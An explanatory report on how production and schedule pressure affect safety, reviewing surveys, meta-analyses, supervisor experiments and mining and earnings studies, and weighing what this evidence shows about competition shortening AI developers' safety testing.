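# Schedule and production pressure: how strong the evidence is, and what it shows about AI release timelines

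## What is production pressure, and what is claimed about AI developers?

Production pressure is pressure on people or organisations to put output, cost or delivery ahead of other aims, including safety. Safety researchers study it in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and health care. People also apply the idea to artificial intelligence, usually arguing that the companies building the most capable AI models compete so hard that they will cut safety testing to release sooner. They compare these companies to NASA, which let its launch schedule override engineers' warnings before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, and to Boeing, which hurried the 737 MAX to keep up with Airbus before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

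The comparison is older than ChatGPT. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda for machine learning, warned that competition may push companies and regulators to take shortcuts, and gave the 737 MAX as its example. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discussed Boeing's race with Airbus in the same section as the launch of Microsoft's AI search engine, which Microsoft's chief executive had announced as the start of a race. When Boeing pleaded guilty to fraud, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024). It argued that AI executives probably do care about safety, but that a looming launch date tempts them to take a shortcut, and a shortcut meant to happen once becomes a habit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) attributed developers' hurry to their fear of losing out to competitors.

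Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this claim in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Their title borrows a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*. Deviance becomes normal when people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they stop seeing it as a breach. They argue that production pressure feeds this process by reversing the burden of proof, so that engineers no longer had to show that a launch was safe and anyone who wanted to stop it had to show that it was unsafe. They think the same reversal has happened at AI companies. They call their contribution conceptual rather than empirical, and concede that the signs they point to, such as safety researchers resigning and companies rewriting their safety policies, are as consistent with an organisation that is learning as with one that is drifting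 from its safety norms.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, accepts that competition can lead rivals to evaluate less and deploy earlier. It adds that liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can change the outcome, so anyone who claims this effect has to show that it occurs in the setting they are discussing.

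### Terms

Definitions of production pressure differ in a way that affects the evidence. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Threat*, a guide for pipeline and energy companies, describes production pressure as an imbalance between production and safety. Some of its examples are pressures, such as deadlines based on overly optimistic assumptions. Others are responses to pressure, such as leaders becoming less strict about procedures when work falls behind, or workers needing shortcuts to meet a deadline. In a questionnaire built on that list, pressure and shortcuts would be correlated partly because shortcuts were counted as pressure. This report uses the term only for the pressure itself, such as a bonus that depends on tonnes shipped, regardless of injuries.

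Schedule pressure is production pressure in the form of a date that leaves less time than people think the work needs. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, turned this into a number:

schedule pressure = (team's estimated time − time management allows) ÷ team's estimated time

A team that asks for ten weeks and gets six is under a pressure of 0.4. The measure depends on an honest estimate, since a team that expects a cut can pad its request. Testers who need two weeks and get them are under a pressure of zero, even if the schedule looks short to outsiders.

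A safety shortcut means skipping, shortening or weakening a step that exists to find or prevent harm. For example, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) reports that a plaintiff suing the subsidiary, Wisk Aero, alleges that, to meet a deadline, the company cut software testing that the US aviation regulator requires. A laboratory that replaces a slow manual test with an automated one that catches the same faults has saved time without taking a safety shortcut.

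A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) also gives the term a legal definition. According to the National Law Review's summary, the act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

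Safety testing means tests for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards, which a developer runs before it releases a model or puts it into wide use. For example, a developer may test whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or whether a user can get round its refusals by rewording a request. Developers give some of this work to outside organisations, called external evaluators. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their use of external evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The testing window is the calendar time that testers have with a model, or a near-final version of it, before release.

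A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and their results. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023. Under the Californian act, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. This report may form part of a system card, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and third parties' role.

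### The claim as a chain of five links

The claim "Competition makes AI companies cut safety testing, and people will get hurt" contains five assertions, and each can be false even if the others are true.

1. **Rivalry brings release dates forward.** A developer hears that a competitor will launch in March and moves its own launch from May to March. The link fails if the company would have released at the same time anyway, or if it holds back because a faulty product would hand customers to the rival.
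2. **Earlier dates put pressure on those who test.** The testers had planned on eight weeks and now have three. This need not follow: the company may start testing earlier, hire more testers or automate part of the work.
3. **Pressure leads to shortcuts.** The testers drop a set of tests, or run it on an early version of the model and not the final one. They might instead work nights, let some other task slide, or refuse to sign off.
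4. **Shortcuts let hazards through.** One of the missing tests would have found a dangerous ability, and nothing else catches it. Often a missing test would have found nothing, or would have repeated another.
5. **Those hazards cause harm.** Somebody exploits the weakness, or the model does damage unprompted, before the developer notices and repairs the fault.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The full chain then has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a person can find every link plausible and still have reason to doubt the whole chain. But much of the public argument depends on only part of the chain. The claim that rivalry shortens testing is true if links 1 to 3 hold, whether or not any harm follows.

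Rivalry can also affect testers when the release date doesn't change. If a company moves staff or computing power from testing to product work, the testers are under production pressure but not schedule pressure, and the chain starts at link 3.

Robert Austin's 2001 paper, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, presents an economic model in which link 3 doesn't require bad character. The developers in the model care about quality, but they also fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. When the deadline is too tight to satisfy both concerns, some of them take shortcuts.

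### Rasmussen's model of drift

The theory behind many of these arguments comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen wanted to explain why large accidents kept happening despite better equipment and more rules. He thought that lists of human errors explained little. People at work hardly ever follow rules to the letter, so after almost any accident an investigator can find somebody who broke one.

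Rasmussen described work as a space with three boundaries. An organisation goes broke if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than people will bear if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which errors and accidents occur. Cook and Rasmussen's *Going Solid* (2005) applies this model to hospitals and describes an organisation's current way of working as a point that moves within these boundaries.

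Two forces act on the point. Management's push for efficiency, which Rasmussen called the "cost gradient", moves it away from the economic boundary. Workers' search for easier ways to do the job, the "effort gradient", moves it away from the workload boundary. People also keep making small adjustments to suit local conditions, which Rasmussen likened to the random movement of molecules in a gas. These adjustments have no overall direction by themselves, but the two gradients favour those that save money or effort. Rasmussen wrote that the result will "very likely" be a systematic migration towards the third boundary.

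People do not see this happening because well-designed systems have several layers of protection. If one department lets its layer lapse, the others still hold, so nothing visibly goes wrong. That department cannot easily know when another has done the same. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The analysis traced the accident to separate decisions about ship design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and crew, each made locally to save money or time. Eventually an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident. If that person had acted differently, something else would probably have set it off later.

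In Rasmussen's model, safety campaigns act as a counter-gradient, pushing people back from the boundary only while the campaigns continue. He put more hope in making the boundary visible, so that people know how close they are and can practise working near it.

The model covers links 2 to 5 and is easy to believe, but as drawn, very little could count against it. It fits a company under pressure that has an accident, because the company migrated, and also one that has none, because a counter-gradient held it back or it has not reached the boundary yet. The cases Rasmussen cites for migration, including Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, are all disasters, so they cannot show how many companies under similar pressure stayed well inside the boundary.

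A fair test of the model would fix the measurements beforehand. Researchers would follow many organisations, including those that never have an accident, and record the pressure on each, its safety efforts, and its safety margin, such as the share of required checks that staff complete in full. The results would count against the model if margins held steady or grew through years of strong cost and workload pressure while safety efforts stayed the same. They would also count against it if margins shrank just as fast in organisations under little pressure, since drift would then have some other cause.

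Measurements of this kind are scarce. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that Rasmussen's diagram specifies no variables, units of movement or measurable boundaries, and proposes some for software. One variable is the share of a program's requests that are repeat attempts. Engineers can set a limit for this share and track whether it moves towards or away from that limit. Krasnovsky has not yet connected the limits to actual service failures, and the method does not measure organisational pressure.

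Barkett and colleagues suggest reading successive versions of AI developers' safety policies to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. If it is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, whereas if it is drifting, they should follow competitive events and grow more permissive. The test is usable but blunt, because a rival's new model is a competitive event that can also bring new safety information.

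### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of pressure and safety come in five main kinds, and they bear on different links.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Links it usually tests |
|---|---|---|
| Survey correlation | Ask workers about pressure and about safety behaviour, and compare the answers | 3 |
| Meta-analysis | Pool the results of many studies, often surveys | 3; where the studies count injuries, 3 to 5 together |
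| Laboratory experiment | Put some people under more pressure than others and watch what they do | 3; in games between rivals, 1 to 3 together |
| Natural experiment | Compare people or firms before and after a change they did not choose | 3 to 5 together |
| Accident investigation | Work back from a known harm through records and testimony | 4 and 5, with 1 to 3 as the history of one case |

A survey can show that people who report more pressure also report more shortcuts, but it cannot easily show which came first. A careless team may have more breakdowns, fall behind and feel pressed as a result. When the same person answers both sets of questions, a general grievance against the employer can affect both sets of answers. Who replies can also skew the results. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) sponsored a survey of trainee anaesthetists. According to the write-up, the low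 response rate carries a risk of selection bias, and the effect of production pressure on patients remains unclear. That effect concerns links 4 and 5, on which a survey of attitudes provides little evidence.

Meta-analysis reduces random error by pooling the results of many studies. It usually reports an average correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so an *r* of 0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent. Pooling also shows how much results differ between workplaces. It cannot correct a flaw that all the studies share. If a hundred surveys cannot separate cause from effect, averaging them gives a precise estimate of the correlation but still does not separate the two.

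Experiments can separate cause from effect because the researcher decides who is put under pressure. In *Workload, Risks, and Goal Framing as Antecedents of Shortcut Behaviors*, Beck, Scholer and Schmidt had 121 people in one study and 144 in another act as air traffic controllers in a simulation. Participants could save time by sending aircraft off the prescribed flight paths, so the researchers could count shortcuts directly instead of asking about them. The simulation was less realistic than actual air traffic control, since no passengers were at risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which rivals choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development, and Unsafe is faster. The game can show how people respond to that trade-off, but not whether real developers face it, because the designers wrote it into the rules.

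Natural experiments recover some of the realism. When the world price of a metal jumps, each extra tonne becomes worth more to the mines that dig it, while nothing changes for other mines. The mines didn't set the price, so if injuries then rise only at the mines that dig that metal, the price is a good candidate for the cause. But researchers can usually count only injuries, not shortcuts. The mines may have hired novices or run longer shifts, and more people working longer hours will have more injuries even if everyone follows the rules.

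Accident investigators find details that the other methods miss, including memos, test records, who objected and who overruled them. They can trace a hazard from a decision to a death, so their work is the best evidence on links 4 and 5 in a single case. But because they know the outcome, they may think the warnings were clearer than they were at the time (hindsight bias). They also study only failures, so they lack a comparison. If nine in ten aerospace projects run under heavy schedule pressure, investigators will find such pressure in about nine in ten accidents even if it has no effect. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit, saying that the three disasters they studied establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

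This research provides the least evidence for links 1 and 2, because most researchers study people who are already under pressure and do not ask where the pressure came from. Testing those two links for AI developers would require records of planned and actual release dates, the time testers asked for and got, and the reasons managers gave for the difference. Journalists' reports of shortened testing provide some of this information.

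## Do work units under more production pressure act less safely?

Judging by surveys of workers, units under more production pressure do act less safely on average, though estimates of the relationship range from almost nothing to strong. The surveys concern link 3 of the causal chain, from pressure to shortcuts. Field experiments with supervisors give better evidence of cause, but researchers have run few of them.

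### Zohar's work on group safety climate

Much of this research builds on management researcher Dov Zohar's work on safety climate, which is workers' shared view of how much priority safety really gets against output. Most companies have a written policy that puts safety first, so workers learn little from the policy itself. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, argue that workers learn the real priority from occasions when safety and speed conflict. For example, when a crew is behind schedule, workers learn whether the policy is meant seriously by seeing whether the supervisor still stops a machine to refit its guard.

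*A group-level model of safety climate* (Zohar, 2000) tested whether crews in the same factory can have different safety climates, using 53 work groups at one manufacturing company. Members of the same group gave similar ratings, but ratings differed between groups. The ratings also predicted each group's "microaccidents", minor injuries that needed medical attention, over the following five months. *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that a company's overall climate affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of their own group. Groups within one company differed because supervisors had some discretion.

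A team can be under heavy production pressure and still have a supervisor who puts safety first, so safety climate is not a measure of pressure. Pressure probably worsens the climate, which in turn leads people to take more shortcuts. He et al. (2019), who reviewed the causes of safety climate, cite studies in which job demands had an effect of their own on it. A study that connects climate to injuries supports only part of the argument, because it doesn't show how far pressure caused the poor climate.

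### How a typical survey works

Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues (2020), in *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, surveyed 1,375 employees in 33 small and medium-sized organisations, in fields ranging from construction to health care. They measured production pressure by asking employees how far they agreed with statements such as "The main focus of this organization is on production—Everything else is secondary", and used separate questions to measure safety climate and workload. Employees also reported how often they ignored safety regulations, took risks to complete a task or failed to use protective equipment, on a scale from 1 (never or almost never) to 5 (very often or always). The average answer was about 2.

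Ghezzi and colleagues wanted to average the ratings of production pressure and safety climate within each organisation. An average means little if colleagues disagree completely, so the researchers first checked how much employees of the same organisation agreed. Employees agreed less about pressure than about climate. Differences between organisations accounted for 31% of the variation in climate ratings but only 15% of the variation in pressure ratings; the rest was between colleagues. On an index where 1 means that colleagues answer identically, climate averaged 0.93 and pressure 0.57. The researchers judged the agreement sufficient for averaging on both measures.

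Pressure correlated with risky behaviour at 0.60 when comparing organisations' averages and at 0.37 when comparing individual employees. Averages often correlate more strongly than individual answers because chance differences between people partly cancel out. The higher figure is also much less certain because it rests on 33 organisations, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

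After the researchers took workload and safety climate into account, each extra point of average pressure, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.44 points more risky behaviour on the five-point scale. The increase was much larger in organisations with a poorer safety climate, where employees thought safety had lower priority. The researchers' coefficients imply an increase of about 0.69 points where the climate was one standard deviation worse than average, and about 0.19 points where it was one standard deviation better.

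*Behaving safely under pressure* (Bronkhorst, 2015) found a similar pattern among more than 6,000 Dutch health care workers. Work pressure was the only job demand directly linked to safety behaviour, and a good safety climate offset some of the harm.

Jiang and Probst (2015) studied safety–production conflict, which arises when workers feel they cannot both meet output demands and work safely. According to Ghezzi and colleagues' summary, workers followed safety rules more in groups with a strong safety climate and less in groups with a strong productivity climate, where workers share the view that the employer rewards output. A strong productivity climate also worsened the conflict's effect on workers' attitudes to reporting accidents.

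### What the meta-analyses found

Several teams have pooled the results of studies like these, but most pooled results on safety climate or job demands in general, not on production pressure specifically.

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, compared personal and workplace factors that might explain unsafe behaviour and accidents. Workers' safety knowledge and motivation were the factors most strongly linked to how safely they behaved, followed closely by safety climate. The group's safety climate was the factor most strongly linked to accidents and injuries.

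Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the climate survey from those that counted them afterward. Many researchers had compared workers' current ratings of climate with past injuries and treated the result as an effect of climate on injuries. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

| What the studies compared | Average correlation | Number of samples | Combined sample size |
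|---|---|---|---|
| Group climate with later injuries | −0.24 | 11 | 448 |
| Earlier injuries with later group climate | −0.29 | 10 | 251 |
| Earlier injuries with an individual's later rating of climate | −0.16 | 32 | 16,011 |

Only the first row fits the usual claim that a poor climate leads to injuries, and it rests on little data. Results also varied widely between studies. After allowing for chance, Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a given setting could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may not go with fewer injuries. The correlation was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because the climate had changed in the meantime.

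One part of safety climate, workers' belief that management was committed to safety, predicted later injuries more consistently. Its average correlation with them was −0.30, with an estimated range across settings of −0.41 to −0.18. Production pressure could easily damage this belief, because workers judge managers' commitment by what they do when safety reduces output.

Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 workers. They found that job demands were associated with burnout, and that burnt-out workers worked less safely. This is a second way pressure can lead to unsafe work, since a tired person may forget a check without ever deciding to skip it. But risks and hazards were the demand with the most consistent links across industries, and the most important demand varied by industry. The study is good evidence that demanding jobs can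 be bad for safety, but weaker evidence about deadlines or output targets.

Clarke (2012), in *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior*, tested whether some work demands leave safety unharmed. Psychologists often divide work stress into two types. Hindrance stressors, such as unclear instructions and red tape, get in the way of the job. Challenge stressors, such as a heavy workload or a tight deadline, take effort but give people a chance to achieve something. Clarke expected hindrance stressors to harm safety and challenge stressors to improve it.

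Hindrances were associated with less rule-following and more injuries. Challenges had almost no correlation with rule-following or injuries, though people who faced more of them participated slightly less in voluntary safety activities and had slightly more near-misses.

This is the most important result against a simple link between pressure and shortcuts, but it is hard to reconcile with the surveys. Among the employees Ghezzi and colleagues studied, those with heavier workloads reported more risky behaviour (a correlation of 0.32), even though workload should count as a challenge. One possible explanation is that the same kind of demand can be a challenge or a hindrance depending on its size. A team that needs ten weeks and gets nine can make up the difference with effort, but one that gets four has to leave something out. If researchers average the two, an effect that exists only in the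 second team will look small.

Testing this explanation would require a measure of the gap between the time people need and the time they get, like the one Nan, Harter and Thomas devised for software teams. Ghezzi and colleagues instead asked people how fast and how hard they had to work. Two people can give the same answer even if only one of them has enough time to do the job properly.

### How big is a correlation of 0.2?

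Suppose that pressure and unsafe behaviour correlate at 0.2 across work units, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Take the half of the units with more pressure. The share of them that also fall in the less safe half is:

share = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

With *r* = 0.2, this comes to 56%, against 44% of the units with less pressure. Out of 100 units, 28 of the 50 more pressed ones would be in the less safe half, and so would 22 of the other 50. The same formula gives these shares for other correlations:

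| Correlation | Units with more pressure that are in the less safe half | Units with less pressure that are in the less safe half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.37 (Ghezzi and colleagues, individuals) | 62% | 38% |
| 0.60 (Ghezzi and colleagues, organisations) | 70% | 30% |

With a correlation of 0.2, knowing that a team is under pressure helps only slightly in predicting whether it takes shortcuts. Someone who guessed that every high-pressure team was in the less safe half of teams would be wrong 44% of the time. The effect could still matter to regulators and insurers, who deal with thousands of teams and care about the total number of accidents.

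A correlation also doesn't measure how unsafe anyone is. Half of the units in an industry fall below the median even if everyone is careful. Whether the difference matters also depends on how often people skip a check and what happens when they do.

### Could something else explain the correlation?

In Ghezzi and colleagues' survey, the same people rated the pressure and reported the risky behaviour, so a grievance against the employer could have affected both answers. People who break safety rules may also blame pressure as an excuse. Averaging by organisation removes differences between individuals, but not a grievance that the whole workforce shares.

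Ghezzi and colleagues checked for this problem by adding a general answering tendency to their statistical model. This improved the model's fit only slightly, which is evidence against a strong bias across all answers. It doesn't rule out that rule-breakers exaggerate the pressure on them, since that would affect only some answers. Researchers could do better by asking half of a unit's members about pressure and the other half about behaviour, or better still, by measuring behaviour from inspections or records, as Zohar did with microaccidents.

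Accidents can also change how people rate their workplace. After a colleague loses a finger, workers who had thought management cared about safety may decide it never did. Beus and colleagues' results fit this, since past injuries predicted group climate (−0.29) at least as well as climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). The difference is too small to show which effect is stronger, but a researcher who compares today's ratings with last year's injuries cannot treat the result as an effect of climate.

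Counting injuries after the survey only partly solves the problem. Dangerous machinery may have injured people last year, which lowered their ratings, and it may injure more people next year because nobody has replaced it. The ratings would then predict the injuries without causing them. Some "safety climate" questionnaires also asked how dangerous the job was, even though a roofer with an excellent supervisor can still have a dangerous job. Beus and colleagues found that such questions made the correlation between past injuries and climate look stronger.

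### Unreported accidents

The biases above mostly make the link look stronger than it is. Unreported accidents can have the opposite effect.

*Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (Probst and Graso, 2013) surveyed 212 copper miners in the southwestern United States. On average, the miners said they had experienced 2.84 accidents and reported 0.49 of them to the company, or about one in six. Miners who felt more production pressure had more accidents, reported fewer of them, and viewed reporting more negatively.

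When crews under more pressure report a smaller share of their accidents, official figures can hide the effect of pressure. Suppose a mine has two crews of the same size. The crew under less pressure has 20 accidents in a year and reports five. The crew under more pressure has 30 and also reports five. The company's records would show no difference between them, although the second crew had 50% more accidents. If that crew had reported only four, it would look safer than the first.

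Under-reporting also occurs outside mining. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. If every crew under-reported at the same rate, injury counts would be smaller and noisier, but neither crew would be favoured. Under-reporting is a more serious problem if pressure itself makes workers report a smaller share of injuries, as Probst and Graso's survey suggests, because crews under more pressure would then look safer than they are.

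Their survey has the same weakness as the others, because each miner supplied both the pressure rating and the number of accidents. A miner who resents the company may remember more accidents, and some of the unreported ones may have been too trivial to mention. Company records are not necessarily objective either, but they and workers' accounts tend to err in different ways, so a study that uses both is more convincing than one that uses either alone.

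### Experiments with supervisors

Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tested whether changing supervisors' priorities would change how safely their workers behaved. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their safety-related exchanges with their line supervisor, to gauge how much priority the supervisor gave safety over speed or schedules. Supervisors received the results as weekly feedback, and their own managers saw them too. In later slides, Zohar lists earplug use and safe behaviour in general as the outcomes, and concludes that training supervisors and then giving them feedback can improve safety.

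Zohar and Polachek ran a stricter test at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. The plant had 364 manufacturing workers in 26 teams. They randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback and used the other 13 as controls. One chosen supervisor was about to retire and declined, so that team swapped places with a randomly chosen control team.

Students telephoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times during the working day. They asked whether, in their most recent conversation, the supervisor had seemed to care about the worker's safety and whether the supervisor had talked about timetables and pushing forward. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two meetings, six weeks apart and each less than an hour long, to see the team's average answers as a bar chart and choose a target for the next round.

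The conversations changed a great deal. On a three-point scale, workers' ratings of how much the supervisor stressed safety rose from 1.84 to 2.78, and their ratings for speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. In the control group both ratings barely moved. The researchers also compared the teams several weeks before and after the programme:

| Measure | Feedback group, before → after | Control group, before → after |
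|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workload as workers felt it (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Safe behaviour, by workers' own account (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The audit is the most valuable measure here because two outside safety consultants inspected every team's area without knowing which teams were in which group, so neither a grievance nor a wish to please the researchers could explain the scores. Relative to the control group, the feedback group gained 1.92 points, about one and a half times the typical spread between teams. That is a large effect for two short meetings, though a trial with 26 teams at one plant can't estimate its size precisely. The workers' own reports improved much less, by about 0.2 points relative to the control group.

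The experiment has other weaknesses. Zohar and Polachek planned to return a year later but had to cancel when the company changed owners, so nobody measured whether the gains lasted. They reported no injury counts, and no output figures that would show whether the safer teams also produced less. Three of the four published average ratings for supervisors' messages about teamwork are below 1, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. This may be a coding or printing error. It does not affect the audit scores, but it lowers confidence in the ratings of the conversations.

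Even so, random assignment should have spread past accidents, dangerous machinery and discontented workers evenly between the two groups, apart from chance. These are therefore poor explanations for the difference in audits, though they could explain the survey results. What supervisors stressed in everyday conversation very probably affected how safely their teams worked. The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from hearing less about speed, because supervisors also talked more about safety and teamwork.

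Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, found similar results outside manufacturing, among 520 employees in five health care organisations. The intervention and comparison groups had similar scores for safety climate and safe behaviour beforehand, and the intervention group scored higher afterwards. Within that group, employees scored better if their own supervisor had supported the programme. Bronkhorst and colleagues list only a handful of earlier experiments of this kind, most of which focused on how supervisors deal with their staff.

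These experiments support the part of link 3 that runs from a supervisor's priorities to a team's behaviour. They also suggest that managers can weaken the link without removing the pressure, since Zohar and Polachek's plant had a heavy workload at the time. But the researchers did not move a deadline or raise a quota. Studies of mines when metal prices rise, and of companies close to missing an earnings target, come closer to testing a change in the pressure itself.

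## What happens to safety when output becomes more valuable or targets come close?

When the price of a metal rises, US mines that produce it have more injuries, and inspectors find more safety violations there. Companies that barely meet stock analysts' profit forecasts also have more injuries, though it is less clear that pressure is the reason.

Company records alone, like surveys, do not establish whether pressure causes injuries, because a badly managed factory may both miss its targets and injure many people. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which pressure changes for reasons outside the firm's control. They have used import competition and drug-review deadlines in this way.

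### Metal prices and mine safety

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, matched the world prices of 16 metal commodities with the records of US mines from 1983 to 2015. US mines must report their injuries, number of employees and hours worked to the government every quarter, and its inspectors visit them regularly.

World prices suit this purpose because no single mine can move them. The United States produces less than 10% of the world's supply of every metal in the study except molybdenum, where its share is about 23%. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to American mines. For example, after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia needed hard currency and sold large amounts of aluminium abroad. The price of aluminium fell, with little effect on the prices of other metals.

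A higher price can affect safety in two opposite ways. It brings in money that a mine can spend on better equipment. But it also makes each hour of production worth more, so the mine gives up more when it stops work for training or maintenance. Economists call this sacrifice an opportunity cost. Charles and colleagues put both effects into a simple model in which a mine tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

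profit = *p* × *q* − *κ* × *A*(*q*, *T*(*q*), *E*) − *R* × *E*

Here *p* is the price of the metal and *q* is the mine's output. *A* is the number of accidents, each of which costs the mine *κ*. Accidents depend on output, safety training (*T*) and safety equipment (*E*), which costs *R* per unit. Training takes time away from production, so *T* falls as *q* rises.

When *p* goes up, the mine produces more, which causes accidents directly and crowds out training. But a richer mine can borrow more cheaply, so *R* falls, the mine buys more equipment, and accidents become less likely. The mathematics doesn't determine which effect is larger.

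The researchers compared each mine with itself a year earlier and related the change in injuries to the change in the metal's price one quarter before. They also allowed for yearly and seasonal changes common to all the mines.

| Outcome | Change after a 1% price rise |
|---|---|
| Employees | +0.24% |
| Total hours worked | +0.33% |
| Number of injuries and illnesses | +0.14% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | +0.15% |
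| Severe injuries (death, permanent disability or days off work) | +0.05% |
| Violations found at routine inspections | +0.13% |
| Violations involving high negligence | +0.05% |

On average, then, the opportunity cost outweighed the benefit of having more money. Several details support a causal reading. Future prices were unrelated to current injuries, so the two were probably not just following the same trend. The researchers counted only violations found in routine inspections, which excluded any found because an accident had brought inspectors to the mine. Inspectors record high negligence when the operator could have known about a danger and had no mitigating excuse, so the increase in these cases points to managers' decisions. Miners had little extra reason to hurry, since their pay rarely depended on the price of the metal.

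Charles and colleagues also studied the effect of money alone. If a company owns both a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more money to spend at the gold mine without making the gold more valuable. A 1% rise in the price of the metals produced by the company's other mines was associated with 0.021% fewer injuries at a given mine. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce had no effect.

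This result helps explain why some earlier studies found more injuries at firms short of money, while others found that injuries rise in economic booms. Both findings can be true, because a boom gives firms money for safety but also a stronger reason to keep production running. However, the estimate for money alone is based on only 79 companies, and the researchers could not observe how much of the extra income reached each mine.

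### How big is the effect of a price rise?

Suppose the price of a metal rises by 20%. If injuries per worker change by 0.153% for each 1% change in price, the new rate is the old one multiplied by:

1.20^0.153 ≈ 1.028

That is an increase of 2.8%. The mines averaged 1.92 injuries per 100 full-time workers per quarter, or nearly eight a year. A mine with 100 full-time workers would have about one more injury every four to five years if the price stayed high. Violations would rise by 2.4%, from about 7.7 to 7.9 in a quarter with an inspection. Even if the price doubled, the same formula would give only 11% more injuries per worker.

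At any one mine this change is small, and a manager would struggle to notice it among ordinary variation. Across a whole industry it means additional injuries, though it is far from a collapse of safety standards.

The claim that each hour of work became more dangerous is also weaker than it seems. Hours rose by 0.33% and injuries by only 0.14%. Taken at face value, that would mean fewer injuries per hour, but the researchers' separate estimate of injuries per full-time worker, which they calculated from hours, shows an increase of 0.15%.

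This conflict probably comes from how the researchers handled zeros. Many mines have quarters without an injury, and about 10% of the observations had no employees. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a small number to each variable before taking its logarithm. The result then depends partly on how large that number is compared with the typical value, so percentages for different outcomes are not strictly comparable. The researchers also tried a Poisson regression, a method for counts that can handle zeros. It gave a 0.12% rise in the number of injuries, with a standard error of 0.07, so the true figure could be close to zero. They did not run this check on injuries per hour.

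The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that high prices lead to more injuries more strongly than the conclusion that they make each hour of work riskier. The figure for violations also needs careful interpretation, because inspectors have more to find at a busier mine.

New workers account for part of the increase. For each 1% rise in price, injuries rose by 0.15% among workers with less than six months at the mine and by 0.05% among longer-serving workers. Hiring new workers during a boom may be unwise, but it is different from skipping safety measures.

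Charles and colleagues also considered whether workers report more injuries in good times because they are less afraid of losing their jobs. Severe injuries are hard to hide, and they increased too, which suggests that greater willingness to report doesn't fully explain the rise.

### Companies that just meet a profit forecast

Pressure can also come from a financial target. Stock analysts forecast companies' profits, and investors may react badly when a company falls even slightly short. Summarizing their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

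Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat the earnings forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. They reasoned that many companies in the first group had strained to reach the forecast. Their data covered 868 firms and 35,350 establishment-years from 2002 to 2011 (an establishment-year is one workplace, such as a factory or shop, observed for one year). After controlling for other factors, they reported that injury and illness rates were 5–15% higher when a firm met or just beat the forecast.

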